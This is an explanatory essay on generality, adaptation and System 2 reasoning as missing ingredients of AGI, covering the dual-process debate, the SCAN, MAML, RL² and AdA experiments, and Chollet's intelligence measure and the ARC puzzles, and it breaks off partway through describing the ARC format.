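# Generality, adaptation and System 2 reasoning as missing ingredients of artificial general intelligence

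## What is said to be missing, and the terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do, or learn to do, the range of things a person can. Many researchers have argued that the leading AI programs of the past decade lacked abilities AGI would need. The programs did well on problems that resembled the ones in their training. But they failed, these researchers argued, on problems that needed many steps that each relied on the one before, combined familiar parts in a new way, or depended on a rule the program had to work out on the spot. *System 2 Reasoning via Generality and Adaptation* (Kim and Kim, 2024) named the missing abilities as deep reasoning, generality and adaptation, and proposed four lines of research to supply them.

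### Networks, training and AGI

Nearly all these programs are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this layer by layer until it produces an output. The weights start out random. In training, an algorithm feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After millions of these corrections, the network usually gives good outputs, although nobody has written a rule for producing them.

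A model's training distribution is the kinds of examples it was trained on and how often each kind appears. Suppose a network has learned to spot tumours in scans from one make of machine. Another scan from that machine falls inside the training distribution, but if the hospital buys a different make, the new scans may fall outside it, and people have to test whether the network still works. For the largest models, even the boundary of the distribution is hard to find, because the training data is so vast that an outsider often cannot tell whether it included a given question or a near copy of it.

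A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of weights, that learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two usual stages of training. Pre-training uses a huge body of text, and post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a reward if the attempt turns out well, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. A chess program can learn this way from wins and losses, without anyone marking individual moves as good or bad.

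Once training ends, a language model's weights normally stay fixed. One of Voss and Jovanović's main complaints in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) is that almost all of a model's knowledge dates from before it is put into use, and that further training on new tasks can damage its performance on old ones. But a model with fixed weights can often do a task correctly after being given a few worked examples in the prompt. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) treats this capacity as a basic feature of such models. Fixed weights therefore do not settle whether a model can adapt, but they limit how long the adaptation lasts, because what the model picks up from a prompt is lost when the prompt is removed.

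The definition of AGI matters here too. Voss, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined the term in 2002 for the title of a book. In the 2023 paper Voss and Jovanović use it for adaptive, at least partly autonomous systems with the general cognitive capabilities typical of humans, and their list of requirements includes learning continuously in real time. Under that definition a model with frozen weights is not AGI however well it performs. Under a definition that looks only at performance, it might be. (The two authors were also recommending a rival design of their own, which is a reason to read their list of requirements with some care.)

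### System 1 and System 2

The vocabulary of the argument comes from psychology. Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed the terms System 1 and System 2, and Daniel Kahneman made them famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). *Of 2 Minds*, a reprint of that book's first chapter, describes System 1 as thinking that runs automatically and quickly, with little or no effort. Examples include completing the phrase "bread and…", hearing hostility in a voice, and driving on an empty road. System 2 is thinking that needs attention and suffers when a person is distracted, such as filling out a tax form or checking a complicated argument.

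Kahneman's best-known example is 17 × 24. Most people see at once that it is a multiplication and that 12,609 cannot be the answer. To get the exact product, they have to recall the procedure from school, carry out its steps in order, and hold each intermediate result in mind while working on the next. The effort widens their pupils until they get the answer, 408, or give up.

The same task can use System 1 in one person and System 2 in another, because practice makes some skills automatic. A strong chess move can come to a master at a glance, while a beginner has to work it out. Kahneman considers System 1 very good at familiar situations and System 2 much too slow to take over routine decisions, so he does not rank slow thinking above fast thinking in general. According to *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (2025), earlier work on language models has largely treated System 2 as superior, which is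 a stronger view than his.

Kahneman calls System 1 and System 2 "fictitious characters", and neither is located in a particular part of the brain. He writes that a sentence such as "System 2 calculates products" is a description, not an explanation. It is shorthand for saying that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort and is hard to do well while turning left into heavy traffic.

### The dispute among psychologists

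Psychologists were arguing over the division between System 1 and System 2 long before anyone applied it to language models. Evans and Stanovich (2013) opened their defense of it with several hostile quotations from the preceding decade, including a 2004 claim that the supporting evidence fits a single system just as well.

The labels cause trouble largely because they bundle several properties together. In the usual picture, a System 1 process is unconscious, efficient, unintended and hard to control, and a System 2 process has the opposite properties. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argued that nobody had shown these properties to go together, that there were good reasons to think they do not, and that psychologists should abandon the typology. They were answering Pennycook and four colleagues, who had responded to their earlier article by saying that the theory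 could rest on a single defining difference instead. Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a defining feature which correlates with nothing else predicts nothing, and they quoted passages in which their critics had themselves listed speed, effort and the other properties together.

A loose correlation among the properties might be enough for the theory to hold as an account of human psychology. The theory would still be a weak guide to machines, because engineers can combine the properties in ways that human brains perhaps do not.

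De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, questions a different assumption, that people can reach certain answers only by deliberating. He accepts that people sometimes think quickly and sometimes deliberate. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but "ten cents" springs to mind. On the traditional account, people who get it right start with ten cents and then correct themselves.

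Experimenters tested this by asking people to answer twice. People had to give the first answer at once, usually under a deadline, while memorising something else, or both. They could take as long as they liked over the second. Most of those whose second answer was right had also been right the first time. De Neys also cites a large study of reasoning problems by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62 to 52 per cent, so deliberation helped, but less than the theory would suggest. He concedes that no experiment can rule out brief deliberation before the first answer, because the theory sets no threshold between intuition and deliberation.

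De Neys also finds a problem with the common view that people switch to System 2 when a hunch conflicts with the answer they would reach by deliberating. To notice the conflict, they would already need that answer, which only System 2 is supposed to produce.

Some researchers think his repairs do not go far enough. Sherman and Klein (2023), in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, accept that the approach is useful but deny that it describes behaviour accurately. Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025), including De Neys, call existing accounts "largely verbal and underspecified" in *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, especially on how and when deliberation begins. AI designers therefore have no tested mechanism to copy if they want a program to think longer about hard problems.

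### What the terms can mean for a machine

AI researchers often use the terms anyway. Jiang and colleagues examined 1,006 papers on language models that cite psychology. Among theories of measurement, judgement and decision-making, dual-process theory (the family of theories that includes Systems 1 and 2) was the most cited, with 236 citations. Researchers typically treat a language model's immediate output as System 1 and add planning or written intermediate steps as System 2.

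Writers differ over which label fits a language model as a whole. Kim and Kim describe most current models as showing System 1 reasoning. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) also counts language models as System 1 machines "by design", because they rely on statistical associations learned from text. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, calls them "quintessential System 2 machines", because they produce text slowly, one piece at a time, and can write out their reasoning. These writers hardly disagree about the facts. A language model is associative in how it stores what it has learned and sequential in how it produces an answer, so the label depends on which property a writer picks, a problem Melnikoff and Bargh warned about.

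The terms System 1 and System 2 are safer as descriptions of behaviour. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* calls the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic", and *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) openly uses the two systems as metaphors for parts of a puzzle-solving program. In this limited sense, a language model does System 2 reasoning when it works through intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought.

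If people often reach the "System 2 answer" without deliberating, a correct answer from a machine does not show that it deliberated. A long chain of thought also does not show that the machine could handle a new kind of task. Kim and Kim include adapting to novel situations in their description of System 2 reasoning, so by their usage any failure to adapt is a failure of System 2. It would be better to test by experiment whether deliberation and adaptation go together.

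### Three separate gaps

Long multiplication is a clear example of multi-step reasoning. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers on paper takes 64 single-digit products, plus carrying and adding, and one slip usually makes the result wrong. If a solver gets each step right with probability *p*, makes errors independently and never catches them, its chance of getting *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it gets a hundred steps right about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, this rises to about 90 per cent. So a model whose accuracy drops sharply on long problems may lack the method, or it may have the method but apply it slightly unreliably. These problems look similar from the outside but need different fixes.

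Generality is the ability to use what one has learned on tasks unlike those in training. For example, a household robot might learn to obey "open the door slowly", "open the drawer", "close the door" and "close the drawer", and then be told to "close the drawer slowly". The robot has practised with every word in the new command, which takes little computation to carry out, but it hasn't seen the words in this combination. A person would have no difficulty, but a network that has learned to associate "slowly" only with opening doors may well fail.

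Adaptation means changing one's behaviour to suit a new task or environment after meeting it. An example is solving a puzzle made of pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the second grid is the first with its largest shape painted red and everything else erased. The solver isn't told this rule and has to work it out from two or three pairs, then apply it to a new grid. The next puzzle has a different rule. The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns, use puzzles in this format.

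Generality and adaptation differ mainly in when the learning happens. The robot learned everything it needed beforehand, whereas the puzzle solver has to learn something after the task arrives.

Ordinary software can have some of these abilities without the others. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers without error but can do nothing else. The program that runs other programs on a computer can execute new combinations of commands for billions of steps, but it never infers a rule from examples. A spam filter that updates whenever its owner flags a message adapts slightly, with almost no reasoning. Kim and Kim judged in 2024 that language models had strong generality but weak adaptation, so the two differed even though both were grouped under System 2.

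Most real tests mix generality, adaptation and System 2 reasoning. A model might find the rule of a grid puzzle but misplace one square in a large grid, and get the same score as a model that never found the rule. A model might also succeed because its training data contained a near copy of the puzzle. An experiment is more informative if it changes one thing at a time, for example by lengthening a multiplication problem without changing the method, or by withholding a single combination of words from a robot's training.

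### Four proposed remedies

Kim and Kim's remedies match the gaps only roughly. Learning intentions from action sequences means recording the steps people take to solve a problem and inferring what they were trying to achieve, so that a model learns the purpose as well as the moves. Neuro-symbolic methods combine a neural network, which handles patterns and messy data well, with explicit rules, programs or logic, which are good for exact multi-step reasoning. Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Reinforcement learning for multi-step reasoning rewards a model when a sequence of steps ends well, in the hope that it will find better sequences than its developers could have written.

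By December 2026, AI systems had solved most of the tests that researchers built to expose these gaps. The early critics may still have been right that the gaps were real, and the gaps may have closed since. Or the tests may have measured a shallower problem, such as a small error rate compounding over many steps. If the gaps were real, it is still unclear which of the four remedies closed them, if any did.

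## 2017 to 2023: failures to recombine learned parts, and training networks to learn new tasks

In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from only the screen pixels and the score. It reached human level or better on 29 of 49 games. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) examined a game the network played badly.

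In Frostbite, the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo and has to get inside before freezing. The network practised for the equivalent of 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two. Later versions reached 96 per cent of the professional's score, but they learned very slowly. One improved version was barely better than random play after two hours and had reached only 19 per cent after 116 hours. Two of the paper's four authors each watched an expert on YouTube for two minutes, played for at most 20 minutes, and beat the professional's average.

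Lake and colleagues attributed the gap to the difference between recognising patterns and building models. The Atari network had learned which joystick movements tend to raise the score for a given pattern of pixels, whereas a person works out what the objects are, what causes what and what the player is trying to do. A person can also use that knowledge to pursue goals they have never practised, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend narrowly to avoid embarrassing them. The network would have needed retraining for each goal. Lake and colleagues wanted machines to have some early grasp of physics and of other people's minds, and to build causal models of the world. They also wanted compositionality, the ability to build new ideas out of familiar parts, and learning to learn, in which experience of earlier tasks speeds up the learning of later ones.

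A reviewer objected that comparing the network with human players was unfair, because people bring years of experience to the game and the network starts from scratch. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this supported their own point that machines should face new tasks as people do, with a great deal of earlier learning to draw on. Their reply leaves open whether networks needed new ingredients or just more prior learning.

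*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) was more pessimistic. Marcus, a psychologist, listed ten limitations of deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers. He regarded many of them as extensions of a single problem, which is that networks give good answers between their training examples (interpolation) but not beyond them (extrapolation).

He had demonstrated this in 1997 on small networks, using the function that returns its input unchanged. He wrote numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit per digit, and trained the networks only on even numbers. They copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14, for example. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no training example had required the last output unit to switch on. The networks of 2018 were much larger, but Marcus thought they had the same weakness. He cited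 an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test. The average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many" and thought AGI would need others too. Some of his examples are out of date. He gave "Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt?" as the kind of question that nobody had tried to answer with deep learning, and chatbots now answer such questions easily. That doesn't refute his argument about extrapolation, because a model trained on a large part of the internet has a training distribution that covers far more of the world than any 2018 network's did.

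Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, made a similar complaint in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019), a lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. He wanted to extend deep learning rather than supplement it with something else, and he labelled its current form System 1 and its future form System 2.

Classical machine learning theory assumes that test data come from the same distribution as training data. Bengio argued that an agent acting in the world cannot rely on this, because its own actions, other agents and new places all change what it encounters. He proposed assuming instead that most changes are local, so that an intervention changes one or two causes and the rest of the world carries on as before. If the parts of a model correspond to the causes, the model has to revise only one or two parts, and a few observations should be enough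 to do it. He connected this to System 2 because conscious thought also deals with a few concepts at a time. Someone who thinks "if I drop the ball, it will fall" predicts one thing from very little else. Bengio suggested that a machine could focus on a few concepts in the same way by using attention, a mechanism by which a network selects which items to process. He also expected meta-learning, or training on many tasks, to help networks reuse learned components in new combinations.

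This was mostly a research programme, with a few early experiments. Bengio and Marcus both cited the same study as evidence that networks were bad at recombining what they had learned.

### The SCAN experiment

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a small command language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. The task is to translate each command into a series of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. A short list of rules gives each command exactly one correct translation.

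Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which were then the standard tool for machine translation. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In SCAN, one network read the command and a second wrote out the actions. They tried 180 variants, ran each five times, and varied which commands they held back from training.

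| Test | Commands in training | Commands in the test | Accuracy of the best variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random split | 80% of all commands, chosen at random | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Longer sequences | All that need up to 22 actions | All that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| New verb "jump" | "Jump" by itself, and every command without it | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" by itself, and every command without it | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |

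The networks did well on the random split, where every test command was new, so they could generalise in one sense. One of the best networks trained on only 4 per cent of the commands, about 840, and still got about 93 per cent of the rest right. A general shortage of examples therefore cannot explain what happened with "jump". The training examples showed what "jump" means and what "twice" does to "walk", "run" and "look", which is enough for a person to work out "jump twice".

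The result for "turn left" helps to explain the failure. The networks were trained on the phrase only by itself, but the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of "walk left" and many other commands, so they were often trained to produce it in context. JUMP occurred only as the translation of "jump". Lake and Baroni also compared the network's hidden states for different commands. The state for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The closest match of any kind for "jump" was 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so nothing it had learned about them carried over.

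Training on a few commands that combined "jump" with other words helped, but accuracy rose gradually. With eight such commands in training, accuracy on the others was 38.3 per cent, and with 32 it was 88.4 per cent. If a system had learned the rule, its accuracy would rise from zero to 100 per cent at once. Even networks that scored well made strange mistakes. One translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

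The failure on longer sequences has at least two causes. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce an output of the right length, its accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, so much of the failure came from stopping too early. Even then, its error rate grew with length, from about 4 per cent at 24 actions to 77 per cent at 48, as one would also expect if small errors accumulated over the steps.

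Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks lacked the ability to extract systematic rules, such as translating "x twice" by writing the translation of x two times. A reasonable objection is that "jump" occurs only by itself in the training data, so a learner that picks up this regularity has made no statistical error. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) says the networks memorised biases that do exist in the training set. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

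Follow-up work gave mixed results. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) removed the problem of the isolated verb by testing networks on new combinations of words they had already seen in other combinations. It found considerable generalisation, but still some failures that looked unsystematic. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, a type more common in image recognition, did better than recurrent ones on SCAN but didn't master any of the rules. An architecture that processed word order and word meaning separately also improved the scores. These results suggest that the 2017 result reflected what networks tend to learn by default. If so, a different kind of training might change that tendency. Lake and Baroni had themselves proposed exposing a network to many small learning problems governed by similar rules and rewarding it for generalising to new ones.

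### Training the starting point

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) presented a general method, usually called MAML, for training networks to learn new tasks. It works with any network trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. The loss L measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest, so training takes small steps in the opposite direction.

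MAML has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the network starts from weights θ, gets a few examples of task *i*, and takes a step of size α:

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

In the outer loop, the algorithm measures how well the adapted weights θᵢ′ do on fresh examples from the same task, adds up the losses over several tasks, and moves the starting weights so as to reduce the total:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

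The outer loop computes the losses with the adapted weights but takes their gradient with respect to θ, the starting weights. The algorithm therefore optimizes θ only for how well the network performs after it has adapted.

The difference this makes is visible in a model with a single weight, θ, that predicts y = θx. In task A the true relation is y = x, and the one example is x = 1, y = 1. In task B it is y = 4x, and the one example is x = 2, y = 8. For simplicity, both loops use the same example for each task. With squared error, the loss is (θ − 1)² for A and (2θ − 8)², or 4(θ − 4)², for B. Ordinary training on both tasks minimises the sum of these losses, which gives θ = 3.4.

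The model now takes one inner step on each task with α = 0.1. This step covers a fifth of the distance to the right answer on task A and four fifths on task B, where the loss is steeper. The losses after adapting are therefore 0.64(θ − 1)² and 0.16(θ − 4)². At θ = 3.4 the slope of their sum is 2.88, so an outer step with β = 0.1 moves the starting weight to about 3.11. Further steps take it down to 1.6, where the sum is smallest.

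| Starting weight | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 (ordinary training) | 7.2 | 3.74 |
| 1.6 (MAML) | 23.4 | 1.15 |

The MAML starting point is the worse of the two models until it is trained on its example. It is close to the solution for task A, which is slow to learn, and a single training step moves it most of the way to the solution for task B.

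Finn and colleagues tried the method on sine waves of varying height and position. After training on many waves, a network could fit a new one from five points, even when all the points lay in one half of the range, because it had learned that the curves repeat. They also tested the method on photographs, giving the network one picture from each of five categories it had not seen in training and having it sort other pictures into those categories. It was right 48.7 per cent of the time, compared with 28.9 per cent for ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning and 20 per cent for guessing.

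The outer loop takes a lot of computation because it needs the gradient of an expression that already contains a gradient. Finn and colleagues found that leaving out these second derivatives lowered accuracy on the photographs only from 48.7 to 48.1 per cent. In the one-weight example, omitting them would make the result somewhat worse, since the starting weight would settle at 2.5. Several years later, researchers used the inner loop again in test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the task it is about to solve.

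### Learning inside a network with fixed weights

MAML still changes the weights for each new task. *RL²* (2016) describes a way of adapting that leaves them alone.

A recurrent network could be trained on a long series of gambling games, each with two slot machines. In every game one machine pays out often and the other rarely, but the machine that pays out often varies from game to game. After the network chooses a machine, its next input includes that choice and the reward it got. The trainers clear the hidden state only when a new game begins, so it carries over from one pull to the next. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over a whole game.

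A fixed preference for the left or the right machine earns little reward here. The weights that earn the most implement a strategy of trying both machines early and then staying with the better one. After training, the weights can stay frozen and the network will still find the better machine in a game it has never played, because it stores what it learns about that game in its hidden state. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight updates as slow learning and the changes in the hidden state as fast adaptation. Nobody has to program the network to explore. It learns to do so because information from the first few attempts raises the reward on all the later ones.

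A language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt works similarly. Pre-training on a vast number of texts serves as the outer loop. The inner loop runs while the model reads the prompt, with its weights fixed.

Several researchers have argued that the resemblance goes further, and that a model reading examples carries out something like gradient descent. The idea is easiest to follow in a simplified form of attention. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes from each example in the prompt a key **k** and a value **v**, which are both lists of numbers. For a question with its own list **q**, simplified attention weights each value by how well its key matches the question, and adds up the results:

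Σⱼ **v**ⱼ(**k**ⱼ · **q**) = (Σⱼ **v**ⱼ**k**ⱼᵀ) **q**

The bracket on the right is a table of numbers that multiplies **q**, as a layer of weights would, and each example adds one product to it. A step of gradient descent on a linear layer also adds, for each example, the product of an error and an input. So reading the examples has the same effect as temporarily changing the weights. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) used this to describe learning from a prompt as implicit fine-tuning, and *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) showed that attention layers of this kind can implement gradient descent.

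The equation is exact only for the simplified attention. Real language models pass the matches through a further nonlinear function, and people's prompts are seldom tidy lists of questions and answers. *Learning without training* (2025) notes that most work on the link with gradient descent assumed prompts of that form. It pursues the related idea that reading a prompt amounts to an implicit update of the weights. The comparison with RL² is unaffected, because it requires only that training on many tasks has produced a network that can learn with its weights fixed.

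### Two demanding tests

By 2023 researchers had scaled up this kind of learning and tested it on much harder problems. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal, a landscape, some objects and a few rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear in their place. The designers could hide the rules, so the agent had to discover them by trial and error.

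Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world reset but the agent kept its memory, as in RL². DeepMind's team trained the agent on episodes of one to six attempts, drawing tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Most random tasks are far too hard or far too easy to teach anything, so an automatic filter kept selecting tasks at the edge of what the agent could do. The filter and the memory both made a large difference to the results. Networks with attention adapted in this world, but ordinary recurrent networks did not.

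The team then froze the weights and tested the agent on 1,000 tasks outside the training set. It scored higher with more attempts on more than 80 per cent of them. The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both the agent and human players. Both improved over the attempts, and the agent's scores rose at least as steeply as the players' did. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so comparing the rates of improvement is more informative than comparing the scores themselves. On a typical task, the agent tried different pairs of objects until it came across a combination that worked, then carried it out more efficiently on later attempts.

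It failed on a few tasks that people solved. In one, the player has to use an object as a tool to move another, a situation that hardly ever arose in training.

The other test, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), returned to SCAN's question of whether networks can recombine learned parts. Lake and Baroni first tested people, whose ability to do this had until then been supported mainly by thought experiments. Twenty-five participants learned an invented language from 14 examples. Some words stood for coloured circles, so "dax" might mean a red one. Others were functions, such as "fep", which showed the preceding word's circle three times, and "kiki", which swapped the order of what came before and after it. Participants then translated ten new phrases and got 80.7 per cent exactly right. Their mistakes followed patterns.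 For example, they often gave one circle per word, as if "fep" were another colour.

The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, which is small by current standards. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. For each language, the network received some examples and had to translate new phrases. Memorising meanings did not help, because they changed between languages. Some of the training answers contained human-like mistakes, at roughly the rate at which people made them. Lake and Baroni then tested the network on the language the participants had learned, which was not in the training set. The best of ten runs got 82.4 per cent right when they sampled its answers, and every item right when they took its most probable answer. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, which is less surprising given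 that its training included them.

They then ran the method, which they call meta-learning for compositionality, on SCAN itself. They kept shuffling the meanings of the words during training, so the network had to work out what "jump" meant from the examples each time. On the "jump" test, a transformer with ordinary training got 99.27 per cent of the commands wrong, while the same kind of network trained with meta-learning got 0.22 per cent wrong. Neural networks could therefore apply a new verb systematically without built-in rules for handling symbols, an ability that had been in doubt since the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn questioned it in 1988. However, the shuffling helped the network by treating words of the same type as interchangeable, and the networks tested in 2017 had failed precisely because they did not group "jump" with the other verbs.

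On SCAN's longer sequences the network with meta-learning got everything wrong. Its error rate was 100 per cent.

### Does the training already contain the new tasks?

AdA adapted to new arrangements of objects and rules but not to using a tool, and the language network handled new words but not longer outputs. Both succeeded on kinds of tasks that training had covered thoroughly. One could therefore object that meta-learning did not enable networks to go beyond their training distribution, and that the limit Marcus described still applies, but to a distribution of tasks instead of examples.

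Lake and Baroni accept much of this. They write that the strategy works when a new task falls within the distribution of training tasks, even if its questions do not resemble the examples given, but that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to handle tasks outside that distribution. DeepMind's team similarly reports that showing AdA how a person solves a task sometimes worked remarkably well, but could not make up for what the training tasks lacked.

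The usual reply is that the training tasks can be made broader, and that people are no different. Lake and Baroni point out that children are not born with an adult's ability to combine functions, and that mathematics, logic and programming take years of education. Lake and colleagues told their reviewer in 2016 that people never start from scratch, and that defence applies equally well to a network that has practised on billions of tasks. Broader training did help AdA, which performed better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with a pool of 200 million. The gap was wider for the larger of two networks.

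That last result supports the reply less than it seems to, because the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. It shows that training on more varied tasks of one kind helps with new tasks of that kind. Lake and Baroni offer a little evidence for a stronger claim, since their best network could also infer some rules that were absent from its meta-learning. But neither study measured how far from the training tasks a new task can be before adaptation fails. Measuring that requires tasks that a system's developers could not have anticipated, which was the idea behind the ARC puzzles.

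People have a lifetime of practice before they first play Frostbite, but they don't prepare for it by training on 25 billion generated variations of the game.

### Recombination in current language models

Researchers can no longer learn much by running the original SCAN test on a leading model. The command language has been public since 2017, and language models' training text already uses "jump" in many combinations. In the original experiment, 32 combinations were enough to raise accuracy to nearly 90 per cent. A model could therefore handle common words well without having learned the rule for combining them, and this weakness would show only with rare or invented words.

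Some recent work looks for other ways to measure the ability to recombine learned parts. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) examines the rules a model can generate, which avoids dividing data into training and test sets. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes what a model does with phrases from how it represents them internally. The distinction matters because, as the odd mistakes with "turn left" showed, a network can score 90 per cent without learning anything a person would recognise as the rule.

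Published assessments of language models have mostly been cautious. Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests in 2023 left it at least an open question whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could recombine words systematically. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) cites a more negative finding, that even state-of-the-art language models could not generalise compositionally. Such a finding applies only to the leading models at the time of testing and is little evidence about those of late 2026.

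The same paper attributes the failure to standard training, which scores each piece of the output separately. A translation with 47 correct actions and one wrong one therefore counts as nearly perfect, even though the translation as a whole is wrong. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning instead, with a reward that depends on the whole output.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) is about the harness, the software around a model that passes it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A harness can split a long command into short ones, give them to the model one at a time and combine the answers. Each short command stays within the lengths the model was trained on, so for a task like SCAN's longer sequences, the network itself would not need to generalise to greater lengths.

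## 2019 to mid-2024: intelligence defined as efficient learning, and the ARC puzzles

AdA and the network that learned invented languages both handled new tasks, but their own developers had written the generators that produced those tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, had argued that such success is weak evidence of intelligence. Developers who know the task in advance can give a system almost any level of skill at it, either through training data or through knowledge they write into the program.

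Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess, and Chollet notes that building it taught researchers little about human thought. When a person plays chess well, it is evidence of a general ability to learn, because they had to learn the game in a limited number of hours with a brain that did not evolve for it. Deep Blue's engineers supplied most of what it needed, so its skill showed very little about its abilities beyond chess.

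Chollet ranked programs by how far they can generalise. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game does not generalise, because none of the positions are new to it. An image classifier that recognises new photographs of cats has local generalisation, since it handles new examples of one known task. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of tasks, including in situations nobody foresaw, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation, which he found only in living things, extends to tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. He thought even the most advanced AI of 2019 arguably fell short of the broad level.

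A situation can also be new to a program but familiar to its developers. Chollet wanted tests that are new to both, because otherwise the developers may have done the generalising for the program.

### The formula

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over the scope of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

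The scope is the set of tasks used to compare learners. Priors are the information about a task that a system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of a good solution to the real task is missing from the shortest program that does perfectly in training. Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty are all measured as fractions of the information in a full solution.

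Suppose two learners reach the same standard at a card game. Learner A's developers built in much of the strategy and trained it on most of the situations it would later meet. Learner B had little of either. The numbers are invented:

| | Learner A | Learner B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Priors | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Result | 0.2 | 1.8 |

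B's result is nine times A's. A factor of three comes from having less to work with, and another factor of three from having to go further beyond its training. If the scope also includes a second game that A cannot play at all, A's average falls to 0.1. (The full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over the possible courses of training.)

Under this definition, a doctor with thirty years' practice scores lower than a novice who reaches the same skill in a month. Chollet intended this, because he wanted to measure the ability to learn rather than accumulated knowledge. This differs somewhat from ordinary usage. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a written dialogue about the paper, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. Anyone who defines AGI by what a system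 can do, regardless of how it acquired the ability, has little use for the denominator of Chollet's fraction.

### What an ARC puzzle is like

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1, along with the paper. It has 1,000 puzzles, of which he made 800 public and kept 200 hidden. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes the format. Each puzzle has at least two example pairs, typically three, and uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver has two attempts to get every cell of the answer right (the original rules allowed three).

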